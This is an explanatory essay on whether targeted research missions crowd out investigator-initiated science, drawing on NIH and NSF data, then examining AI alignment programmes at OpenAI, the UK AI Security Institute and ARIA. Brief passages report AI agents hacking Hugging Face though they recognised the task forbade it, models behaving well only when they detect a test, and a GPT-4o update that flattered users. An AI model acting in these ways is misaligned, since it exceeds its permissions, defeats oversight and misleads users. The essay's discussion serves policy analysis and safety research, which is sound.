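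The NSF has also shifted money internally. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, shows that its research account was $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026. Over those two years, the budget of its technology directorate, which Congress authorised in 2022 to turn research into products, rose by 46% to $901 million. The six older research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%, with cuts of 27% in biology and 40% in the social sciences. Widder, a longtime advocate for the NSF, doesn't attribute all of these losses to the new directorate. Its gain equals only about a third of them, and most of the remaining money went to cross-disciplinary programmes, running costs and polar research. The shift also began before Genesis, so the mission can't have caused all of it.

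## Whether targeted programmes crowd out investigator-initiated science

Scientists have objected to most large research missions, arguing that the money would come out of projects they propose themselves. Biologists feared this about the genome project, and the proposed cut to the National Science Foundation revived the argument in 2026.

Crowding out can take three forms. A funder with a fixed budget may pay for the mission by awarding fewer open grants. Scientists may drop their own questions to work on the mission. The extra money may also raise researchers' pay and so buy less research than its sponsors expected. Paying for the mission with new money protects the open grants, but it doesn't stop scientists from changing topics, and it makes a rise in pay more likely.

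### Moving a tenth of the budget

Suppose a medical research agency has $500 million a year for new grants of $500,000 each. It receives 5,000 applications on questions that scientists chose themselves and funds 1,000 of them, a success rate of 20%. Ministers now want 100 grants for tuberculosis, at a cost of $50 million, or a tenth of the pool. The effect on other scientists depends on where the money and the applicants come from. (All the figures are invented.)

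| | Open grants | Open applications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tuberculosis call | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20% |
| The agency moves $50 million, and everyone still applies for open grants | 900 | 5,000 | 18% |
| The agency moves $50 million, and 500 applicants switch to tuberculosis | 900 | 4,500 | 20% |
| The $50 million is new, and everyone still applies for open grants | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20% |
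| The $50 million is new, and 500 applicants switch to tuberculosis | 1,000 | 4,500 | 22% |
| The new money ends, and 500 newcomers it attracted apply for open grants | 1,000 | 5,500 | 18% |

Success rates are an unreliable measure of whether targeted programmes crowd out investigator-initiated science. The success rate for investigator-initiated grants can stay at 20% while the number funded falls from 1,000 to 900, if applications also fall by 10%. The rate can also fall without any cut to the open pool, because researchers who entered a field for targeted funding, such as a tuberculosis programme, still need grants when that funding ends.

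The damage is much greater if ministers take a tenth of everything the agency spends on grants. If grants last five years and the agency pays them in annual instalments, it spends $2.5 billion a year but has already promised $2 billion of that. Taking $250 million from the remaining $500 million would halve the number of new open grants and cut the success rate to 10%. These proportions are realistic. In 2024 only about 22% of the National Cancer Institute's money for project grants went to new grants and competitive renewals, according to its *Number of RPG Awards*. Most of the rest went to grants awarded in earlier years.

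How much science is lost also depends on how well reviewers rank proposals. An agency with less money drops the lowest-ranked proposals it would otherwise have funded. If the rankings are reliable, these are less promising than the average grant. If reviewers can't really distinguish between proposals near the funding cutoff, the dropped proposals may be as good as many the agency still funds.

### Paying scientists to change topic

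In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists respond to NIH's requests for applications, which set aside money for research on a stated topic. He estimated how a scientist's decision to apply depended on the amount of money offered and on how closely the call matched their earlier work. He also accounted for competition, because a call offering more money attracts more applicants and so lowers everyone's chance of winning.

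Scientists were much more likely to respond to calls close to their existing work, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. In an earlier version of the study, Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which he considered a small difference, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year (Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018)). At that price, moving 200 scientists this far would cost an extra $200 million a year, enough for 400 of the grants in the invented example.

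A modest targeted call therefore probably draws few researchers away from distant subjects, and most applicants will already work in or near the targeted field. This limits the harm to other fields, but it also reduces what the call achieves, because some winners would have done similar research anyway.

Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. In his summary for LSE (2019), he reports that winners published more than losers and that their papers were closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. A field that loses scientists to a targeted call may therefore get many of them back, and keeping them on the mission requires continued funding.

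The earlier version of the study found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal. The published version is more favourable to targeting. It suggests that the greater productivity of scientists who pursue targeted grants may more than offset the high cost of attracting them. If so, the open competition may be losing some of its best applicants for a few years, a drawback to weigh against the better results. Myers's estimates come from biomedical scientists choosing among NIH calls, so they are a weak guide to a mission that would require hundreds of physicists to work on vaccines.

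Scientists who move far from their previous research tend to produce less influential work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far each new paper or patent was from its author's previous work. They analysed 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents, according to Nature Asia (2025). The further researchers moved, the harder they found it to publish and the fewer citations they received. They were also less likely to write a paper among the 5% most cited. Patents showed a similar pattern.

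The Covid-19 pandemic is the closest case to a mission in Hill and colleagues' data, because many researchers switched to an urgent problem at once. Covid papers generally had more impact than other papers, since so many people wanted the information. But they too had much less impact when their authors came from distant fields. Hill and colleagues found this penalty across different fields, career stages and kinds of funding.

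When researchers change topic, their old field loses an expert and their new one gains a beginner, as when a specialist in malaria parasites moves to tuberculosis. But citations measure attention from other researchers, which is a poor guide to a paper's value in an emergency. Researchers who change field may also differ from those who stay, for example because their earlier work had stalled. A mission on a neglected problem may have few specialists to call on, in which case a moderately successful newcomer is much better than nobody.

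### When the money raises pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that most research spending goes on salaries. A government can double a budget within a year, far faster than the number of experienced physicists can grow. Using survey data on pay, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly in occupations linked to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

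If a government spends 10% more on researchers and their pay rises by 3%, it gets only about 6.8% more work. An estimate that ignored the pay rise would overstate the increase by almost half. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high for this reason. Companies that receive no federal money also have to pay researchers more, so some of them do less research.

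Goolsbee studied government research spending in general, so his finding applies to open grants as well as missions. A mission is more likely to drive up researchers' pay if it concentrates its money on a few specialists and has to produce results quickly. Over time, higher pay should attract more students to the field, so the government gets more research for its money. Biomedical laboratories may be able to expand faster than aircraft companies did, because they rely heavily on doctoral students and researchers from abroad.

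### What targeted and open grants produce

If a mission displaces open grants, the loss depends on what those grants would have produced. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) linked NIH grants to patents over 27 years. The sample contained 365,380 grants, according to SSTI. Only 8.4% led directly to a patent, usually held by a university or hospital. But about 31% produced research that private-sector patents later cited.

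About 35% of grants for research on a particular disease "led to patents", compared with 30% of other grants, according to the MIT press release *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017). These figures must include patents that only cited the funded research, since so few grants produced patents themselves. Overall, Li and colleagues found no systematic difference between basic and applied grants in how often patents cited the resulting research.

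This is evidence against the idea that basic research seldom has practical uses, but it does not directly test targeting, because a scientist can propose a study of tuberculosis in an open competition and NIH can reserve money for a basic question. A patent may also cite a paper that its inventor did not need, and a count of patents gives a minor change to a pill the same weight as a new class of drug.

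In a 2019 study, Azoulay and Sampat, with Li and Joshua Graff Zivin, addressed the problem of cause and effect by using the way NIH selects grants. Its review committees mostly judge applications by area of science, but its institutes pay for them largely by disease. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different results because one institute's money runs out sooner. The economists compared areas that gained funding by chance in this way with areas that didn't, and estimated that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 to 2.8 more private-sector patents, depending on the version of the study. In an early version, they reported that about half of these patents were mainly relevant to a different disease from the one NIH had funded.

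This finding weakens both sides' arguments. Supporters and critics who judge a tuberculosis mission only by its tuberculosis patents would miss about half of its benefits. But the grants it displaced would also have had benefits outside their own fields, and some might have helped tuberculosis patients. If half the benefits of research fall outside the target disease, a funder who chooses a disease has less control over the results than it seems.

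*NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (NBER) also reports that NIH funding did not crowd out private investment in other areas of research. This is compatible with Goolsbee's result. If NIH spending raises pay for biologists throughout the country, it raises costs in lucky and unlucky research areas alike, so comparing them won't reveal the effect.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares NIH grants with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity that gives selected scientists long-term funding and considerable freedom. According to MIT News, NIH grants last three to five years, have more specific aims and stop at once if they are not renewed. The economists took 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, tracked their work up to 2006, and compared them with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and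 92 who held an NIH award for especially promising projects.

The HHMI scientists published high-impact papers at a much higher rate. They also started using new keywords to describe their research, which suggests they explored new subjects. The economists adjusted for the scientists' earlier achievements, but HHMI may still have picked people who were about to do well.

The NIH scientists in this study, like those funded by HHMI, had mostly chosen their own questions. The study is therefore better evidence for patient funding than against targeted research, though people sometimes cite it as evidence against targeting. A mission could fund a tuberculosis researcher for seven years and let her decide how to use the time, while an open competition that requires detailed aims and quick results can discourage exploration. A mission with frequent milestones, however, would probably resemble the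 NIH grants more than HHMI's support.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies can show how much funding investigator-initiated research would have received without the mission. If a health minister cancelled a $50 million tuberculosis programme, the money might go to open grants or back to the finance ministry. Legislators often vote to fund research on a specific disease when they wouldn't vote to fund research in general. It is unlikely, for example, that all the extra money NIH has spent on Alzheimer's since 2011 would otherwise have gone to scientists' own proposals.

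Targeted calls can also bring in people. In *The NOFO Graveyard*, Ginexi (2026) describes a call she set up during her 22 years as an NIH programme officer. She thought that doctoral students in the behavioural sciences were learning too little about large datasets, and that no university would fix this through an ordinary grant application. She persuaded 11 NIH institutes to support a training scheme costing $2 million a year. NIH issued the call in 2019, and more than 100 students have since been through the programme. Ginexi is defending her own work, and some of these students might have learned the same skills elsewhere. But her example shows why counting lost open grants can't fully measure the effect of targeted programmes on science.

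A funder could test some of this fairly cheaply by listing 40 suitable topics, issuing calls on 20 chosen at random, and following researchers in all 40 fields for ten years. The results would show how many people each call attracted, where they came from and what happened to the work they left, but not how politicians would have set the budget.

### NIH turns away from targeted calls

NIH moved sharply towards targeted research between 1998 and 2007. The share of its new project grants awarded in response to a request for applications rose from 12.1% to 22.0%, according to NIH's *Targeted Research* (2008). Over the same period, the success rate for all project grants fell from 31% to 21%.

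NIH's success rate fell between 1998 and 2007 because applications almost doubled, from 24,151 to 47,455, not because targeted calls left fewer competitive project grants. NIH awarded about a third more of those grants in 2007 than in 1998, and its total budget more than doubled. This looks like the last row of the invented table on a much larger scale, with the extra money attracting applicants who kept applying after the growth stopped.

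In 2025 NIH began cutting the number of its active funding calls, from more than 800 at the start of the year to fewer than 500 at the end, according to *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape* (Lorsch, 2026). Jon Lorsch, who is in charge of NIH's grants to outside researchers, argues that narrow calls can prevent scientists from proposing unexpected ideas and waste applicants' time as they search for the right one. He says some calls attracted very few applications or none. NIH's institutes can still issue targeted calls when they see a strong need.

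Ginexi counts new calls instead of active ones and finds a much steeper fall. NIH posted 120 in 2025, down from an average of 724 in the two years before, and 17 in 2026 up to 24 March. The two sets of figures are compatible because a call can stay open for years after NIH posts it. She objects that targeted calls never crowded out open grants, which have always been the larger part of NIH's portfolio. She also says each new call now needs approval from the NIH director's office, the health department and the White House budget office, so political appointees have more influence over which topics are chosen.

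The cancer institute's figures support her on the size of the problem. In 2024 requests for applications accounted for 108 of its 1,224 competitive project grants and 12.4% of the money. If the institute had instead spent that money on other grants of average size, it could have funded about 49 more grants in total, raising its success rate from 13.6% to roughly 14.2%, assuming the same number of applications. These figures don't cover all its spending on topics it has chosen, because they leave out contracts, which paid for most of its virus programme in the 1970s. But they suggest that abolishing targeted grants would do little to help applicants with their own ideas.

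So far, cutting the calls has not made open grants easier to win. The success rate for project grants fell from 18.5% in 2024 to 13.0% in 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). The number of competitive awards fell by a fifth, to 8,161, while applications rose by 13%. If applications had not increased, the rate would still have fallen to about 14.7%, so the drop in awards accounts for most of the decline.

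The main reason for the drop was probably that NIH, which used to pay for most grants a year at a time, began paying for more of them in full at the start. Paying up front for a five-year grant of $600,000 a year takes $3 million at once, enough for the first year of five such grants. In 2025 NIH committed about $2.1 billion to competitive project grants funded up front, more than twice as much as the year before, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). Those grants will need no money in later years, so some of the loss should be temporary. Ginexi also accepts that this change, not the loss of targeted calls, was the likely cause.

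By the end of fiscal 2026, the total number of competitive NIH grants had recovered to within 2% of its 2024 level, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges. NIH was still posting few targeted calls, at least early in the year, but this doesn't show that cutting them helped, because a government shutdown delayed awards, NIH had ended many existing grants, and Congress limited how much NIH could pay up front. At the National Cancer Institute, the targeted share of competitive funding fell from 12.4% to 9.8% in 2025, but the institute warns that its figures for the two years are not comparable.

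NIH also steers research in other ways. It publishes a list of "highlighted topics", with more than 30 posted by March 2026, and encourages scientists to submit their own proposals on these topics through its open calls. In 2026 its institutes published policies naming topics they may consider when deciding which applications to fund, according to WashU's *NIH Funding Policy Updates and Considerations* (2026). An application may therefore count as investigator-initiated even though the scientist chose the subject from NIH's list. Targeted spending was easier to measure under the old requests for applications because they had published budgets.

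### When displacement is likely

A mission is most likely to displace open grants when politicians announce it without adding to the budget and the funder has already committed most of its money to existing grants. Even a small programme can then take a large share of the money left for new grants that year. It does less harm if the funder builds it up over several years as old grants end. New money avoids the immediate loss of open grants, but the funder needs a plan for the researchers the mission attracts. Otherwise they will all apply for open grants when it closes.

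Whether a programme draws researchers away from other work depends more on how scarce they are. If a country has 60 tuberculosis immunologists and a new programme needs 100 within two years, it must raise their pay, hire abroad or persuade specialists in other diseases to switch. Myers's results suggest that switching will be expensive, and the pivot study suggests that many who switch will do less influential work at first. Training more immunologists would reduce both problems, but a new doctoral student takes about five years to qualify, which is too long to meet a two-year deadline.

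A small call close to existing research carries much less risk of crowding out other work, because its winners give up little and other fields lose few people. The funder should worry more about whether the call changes what scientists work on. It could find out by comparing the winners' projects with what the same scientists had proposed before the call.

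## Attempts to fund AI alignment as a mission

AI alignment means making AI systems reliably act as intended, including when they are more capable than the people overseeing them. Companies train AI models partly by having people compare answers and then making the preferred kind more likely. This works badly when people can't tell which answer is better. A programmer can check ten lines of code, but she may miss a flaw in a million lines that a model wrote, and training could then reward code that only looks correct. For this reason, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) predicted that existing methods would fail for AI much smarter than humans.

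OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up its own programme to solve AI alignment. The programme had a goal, a target date and a single team in charge, but it wasn't a research mission in the strict sense because it was not publicly funded. Britain has two public programmes. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs the Alignment Project, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, runs Safeguarded AI.

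| | Superalignment | Alignment Project | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | OpenAI | AISI chose the topic, applicants the questions | An ARIA programme director |
| What would count as finished | Evidence that convinces other researchers | Not stated | At first, a safer and better AI system for one industry; now, proof tools and verified software |
| Date | July 2027 | None | End of 2027 |
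| Routes | One main plan | 60 projects | One method, mathematical proof, with several applications |
| Resources | A promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power as of July 2023 | £27 million | £59 million |
| What it displaced | Some computing power for other OpenAI work | Unknown | Unknown |

### OpenAI's four-year plan

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI set a short deadline because it thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030, but it didn't say how it chose four years.

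The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale it up. It would train this automated researcher by having other AI systems help people judge work that was too hard for them to evaluate alone. The team would also study how models behave on tasks that nobody can check, and automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the models. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

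The plan assumed that people could check an automated researcher of roughly human ability, and that each aligned system could help align a stronger one. A flaw that people missed in the first system might therefore affect every later one.

OpenAI said that solving the alignment problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. It did not say who would judge this or by what test, but its criterion for success was still more specific than any Congress had set for cancer in 1971.

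### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI could control how much computing power the team received, though nobody could guarantee the scientific result. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got anything close to this, according to about six people familiar with its work. Managers gave the team far less in the quarterly budget and routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

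One of the sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 (an invented figure). The promise could have meant 20,000 chips in each of the four years, or 5,000 in each. It could also have meant 1,000 or 2,000 a year for three years and most of the chips in the fourth, in which case OpenAI wasn't yet behind schedule when it disbanded the team after ten months. And if OpenAI's stock of chips grew tenfold, 20,000 chips would be only 2% of the total.

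Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever did not help run the team after that, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it more chips. He left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike resigned two days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. OpenAI then reassigned the team's remaining 25 or so members.

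Kahn's anonymous sources agreed that there was a shortage, and Leike said the same under his own name, though one source disagreed with the others about whether it began before the fight over Altman or got worse because of it. The team published one notable result, an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI's other work seems to have taken resources from the mission, which is the reverse of a mission crowding out other work.

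### OpenAI's later approach

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced Superalignment with another programme with a defined end state and a deadline. When the team closed, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Citing the newsletter Platformer, Çıtak (2026) reported in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that OpenAI had dissolved a later group, the mission alignment team, in February 2026, moved its members to other divisions and made its leader chief futurist.

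OpenAI says it still invests heavily in alignment. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes this work as closely tied to building and releasing models. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI now writes "safety cases" before training runs it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

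Safety cases give managers a reason to stop before each major training run, whereas the four-year goal gave them none until 2027. Safety cases are useful only if someone is willing to reject weak ones. OpenAI writes its own, although Altman said the company was "excited by ideas like independent auditors".

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 of them, at an average of about £450,000 each.

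The projects differ widely. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems, and whether designers should make some systems forget things. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method that should give more predictable results.

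This is a targeted call rather than a mission, because AISI chose the topic but set no end state or date, and a failure at Stanford would give it no reason to move money to LawZero. AISI gets more involved than most funders by offering researchers computing power and advice from its own alignment team. A call is a sensible choice when nobody knows which approach will work, because each failure costs at most £1 million. The call also lets economists apply methods they already know, so they may avoid some of the penalty that Hill and colleagues found when researchers move to distant subjects.

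OpenAI's reason for contributing also supports funding many approaches. It wants independent researchers to pursue ideas that would still be useful if today's main methods stop working as AI improves. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the fund, but says its money doesn't influence which projects AISI selects. Anthropic and Microsoft, which also sell AI systems, are among the other funders. A researcher whose results embarrassed one of these companies might reasonably worry about getting another grant, even if nobody had interfered with the first one.

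When AISI announced the 60 grants, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Some of the researchers the first round attracted may return to their old subjects when their grants end, as Myers's study of medical research would suggest.

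### How a gatekeeper would work

ARIA gave Safeguarded AI £59 million. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, thought that testing could never show a powerful AI system to be safe, because testers can't try every situation. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within limits that people had agreed.

For an electricity grid, engineers and AI models would first build a mathematical model of the grid, which people would check. They would then set a safety limit, such as a daily blackout risk below one in a million (an invented number). Next, they would train an AI controller and have another AI search for a proof that the controller stays within the limit. A small program, itself proven correct, would check the proof. If the proof failed, a more cautious backup controller would take over.

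Nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But the proof would apply only to the mathematical model. If the engineers had left out the risk of ice bringing down power lines, the controller could pass every check and still black out a city in winter.

The original goal was to demonstrate AI in at least one narrow field, such as grid management or clinical trials. The AI had to perform better and more robustly than the existing system, and its full use had to be worth billions of pounds. This test is fairly clear, although the value of full use has to be forecast.

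Dalrymple hoped that success would also persuade governments and companies to use advanced AI only with such guarantees. In his simplified model, they could rationally agree to this if the research took less than 15 years and offered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. He put current perceptions at 30 years and 3%. These figures were illustrative assumptions, but they show how much he hoped one demonstration would change those perceptions.

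### Two cancelled stages

ARIA divided the programme into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. It planned to give a single non-profit organisation £18 million for the machine learning work, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for those proposals, ARIA cancelled the stage. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the teams. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools.

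ARIA later cancelled the second stage of applications in physical systems too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had shown that high-risk AI would become openly available, so the agency turned to cybersecurity, where it saw the most urgent need. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped him run the programme, replaced him. In a new plan from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to prove that software and other critical systems work correctly.

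Such proofs have been too expensive for most software. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took about 27 person-years. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, tests whether AI can make the work much faster. Each team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. An independent team then tries to break into it for a week, and the builders spend another week reviewing the results and choosing their next target. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects and has invited further proposals on a rolling basis since September. All projects must finish by the end of November 2027.

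Safeguarded AI is the more mission-like of the two British programmes because it has an end date and a director who can redirect the money. ARIA also abandoned a major stage less than two years after publishing its plan, something critics of missions doubt governments will do. But ARIA changed the programme's goal as well as its method. The new programme would succeed if it produced a secure firewall, whereas the old one would still have had to show an AI system running something valuable within proven limits.

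The programme's connection to alignment is now weaker. Verified software could limit the damage a misaligned AI system does, but it can't make the system act as intended. One aim of the new projects is to contain AI agents. The programme relies on AI to do much of its work, so Ammann lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". To that extent, the programme needs other people to make progress on alignment.

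### Larger proposals

In a 2023 article for Politico, the economist Samuel Hammond called for a far bigger effort, a Manhattan Project for AI safety. He wanted the US government to bring the leading AI companies together and build its own highly secure data centres, where researchers could test dangerous models. The original Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Even before adjusting for inflation since then, that is nearly 200 times the combined funding of Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project, which is about £86 million ($115 million).

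Public ownership would address part of what went wrong at OpenAI, because a company's managers couldn't divert the government's chips to their own products. The government might still divert the chips to other uses. A laboratory with the best models and the tightest security would interest the armed forces, and secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether safety was still the main goal.

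AE Studio, an American software company that also does alignment research, has argued for funding "neglected approaches". It thinks existing lines of research may not be enough, so funders should support many unusual ideas even if each is unlikely to work. Such a program could grow out of something like the Alignment Project and wouldn't need a single owner. But it would need reviewers who can tell a neglected idea from one that researchers have ignored for good reason, and someone to develop any ideas that succeed.

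Others have suggested an AI version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One was the "Demis Plan", apparently named after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Jagran Josh's *Why Sam Altman Rejects GPU Monopoly for Safe AI Development* describes it as a plan to merge the leading AI laboratories into one organisation like CERN. Altman was reportedly neutral about it and preferred international inspectors.

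CERN is an imperfect model for a merged AI laboratory. It belongs to its member governments, publishes its research and doesn't sell products, while the AI laboratories belong to competing companies with investors to repay. The main purpose of a merger would be to end the race between them. That might leave more time and computing power for alignment, but the merged laboratory would still have to decide how much of each to devote to it. It would also need to keep rival research teams, since outside laboratories might not have models advanced enough to check its results.

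## Whether "solve alignment" can work as a mission

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI safety usually assume that a large enough effort could solve alignment. Friederich and Dung (2026) question this in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*. They think current discussion often treats alignment as a natural kind and a mainly technical and scientific problem, and assumes that it is binary, realistically achievable, and easy to define in measurable terms. They argue that any of these assumptions may be false, and that the framing may lead people to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible.

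### Testing the five assumptions

Today's AI systems can be more or less aligned. A chatbot that invents a source in one answer out of fifty is better than one that does so in one out of five. Treating alignment as binary, so that a system either has it or doesn't, makes more sense for much more capable AI. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that researchers must solve alignment before anyone trains a system whose errors could cause human extinction, because they can't rely on trial and error. But only the decision to train the system has to be yes or no, and the evidence for that decision still comes in degrees. A vaccine regulator similarly has to either grant or refuse a license based on an efficacy that could be 40% or 90%.

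Alignment doesn't look much like a natural kind, a category that exists however people choose to sort things, such as gold, whose atoms all have 79 protons. Dung, in a manuscript not yet peer-reviewed, notes that the word covers several concepts. An AI system might follow a user's instructions, do what the user meant, or do what is good for the user, and these differ when a gambler asks for betting tips. This matters for a mission because a solution to one version may do little for another, just as the drugs for childhood leukaemia did much less against solid tumours.

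Much of the alignment problem is technical. No law can fix a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. But engineers can't settle whose wishes should count when users, shareholders and voters disagree. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a GPT-4o update that users rated highly but that flattered them so much that OpenAI withdrew it. A mission can start from a decision about whose wishes count, but somebody has to make that decision first, and a panel of computer scientists has no special authority to do so.

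Nobody knows whether alignment is achievable. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 36% of respondents thought it harder than other problems in AI and 21% much harder, though they answered before today's models existed. Whether it is achievable also depends on how long the solution has to last. *AI Survival Stories* considers the chance of an alignment failure over thousands of years, and no research programme could show that its solution would last that long.

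Some misalignment is easy to identify. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, they recognised that their task didn't allow the attack and continued anyway, which almost any definition of misalignment would cover. Alignment is much harder to measure in systems whose work people can't check, and a mission would mainly be for those systems. A funder under pressure to show results might therefore measure only the easy cases and report them as progress on the whole problem, much as the European Commission counted cities' climate plans towards its target for climate-neutral cities.

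### Whether the framing speeds up AI

Talk of solving alignment could plausibly encourage faster AI development. A government that expects a research team to solve the problem by 2030 has less reason to slow down AI companies in 2027. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were also races, and politicians may copy the racing before their other features. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people at all intellectual work.

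The same framing can support the opposite policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, also treats alignment as solvable, but concludes that all AI development should stop until it is solved. The framing's effect on policy seems to depend on whether people think alignment must be solved before powerful AI is built or can be solved at the same time.

Others worry about what the framing displaces. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to alignment-focused safety research, and objects that possible superintelligence now ranks above questions such as democratic governance. This funding shows that the idea attracts money, but the same donors might not otherwise have funded work on democracy.

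### Großmann's objections

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence makes the more sweeping argument that alignment is ill-defined, has no general solution, and wouldn't be enough to make society safe anyway.

People's values conflict and change over time, and AI can change them. If people get used to letting AI agents make decisions, they may come to accept a system they would once have rejected. Großmann also warns against judging alignment by results. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, it would have done what its makers wanted, whatever harm language models caused later. He concludes that researchers should fix the target in advance, as a mission does by defining its end state. Conflicting and changing values are a serious problem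 for a mission that targets "human values", but a much less serious one for a mission that targets a stated behaviour in a stated setting.

Großmann's argument that alignment is unsolvable rests partly on mathematics. No procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a given property, unless the property is trivial. Even for fairly simple neural networks, checking a basic property can take an impractically long time in the worst case. He accepts that restricted systems may be easier to check. Software engineers already rely on this, and they were able to verify the seL4 operating system core because they wrote it in a form that they could verify. Today's large AI models are much harder to verify because training doesn't give them such a structure.

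He adds that rare failures accumulate. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it 500 million times a day (invented figures), it fails 500 times a day. Society can tolerate that many failures if each is bad advice about a recipe, but not if each is help with a biological weapon.

Großmann's last objection is that well-behaved systems can still do damage together. AI makes it easy to submit hundreds of objections or applications to a public office designed for the number people could write by hand. Each may be legitimate, but together they could overwhelm the staff. He wants money spent now on making institutions more resilient. This is good advice for a government that expects alignment to remove every risk from AI, but a mission can be worthwhile without doing so.

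### Proving that something will never happen

Apollo met its goal with one safe return from the Moon, but alignment researchers have to show that a dangerous failure will not happen. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) calls this an evidence-of-absence problem.

Testers need about 3 million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below one in a million. A system that fails each test with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests, and this chance falls to 5% after roughly 3/*p* tests. The result applies to real use only if the tests resemble it.

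Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They have decades of accident records, and inspecting an aircraft doesn't change how it flies, but an AI model might behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Navaie thinks no finite set of tests can fully establish that a general-purpose system is safe. He would instead require stronger evidence where a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse, and make the evidence easier for outsiders to check.

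In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and he classified the papers alone, but his calculation suggests that the true share of papers citing any of these checks is unlikely to be above 28%. A mission could pay for such checks, which earn individual researchers little credit.

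### Managing the problem and measuring it

The forum post compares alignment to marriage and international relations, which people manage and renegotiate but never solve. One commenter replied that a system generally competent at managing such things would count as a solution. That may be right, but building such a system could be as hard as the original problem.

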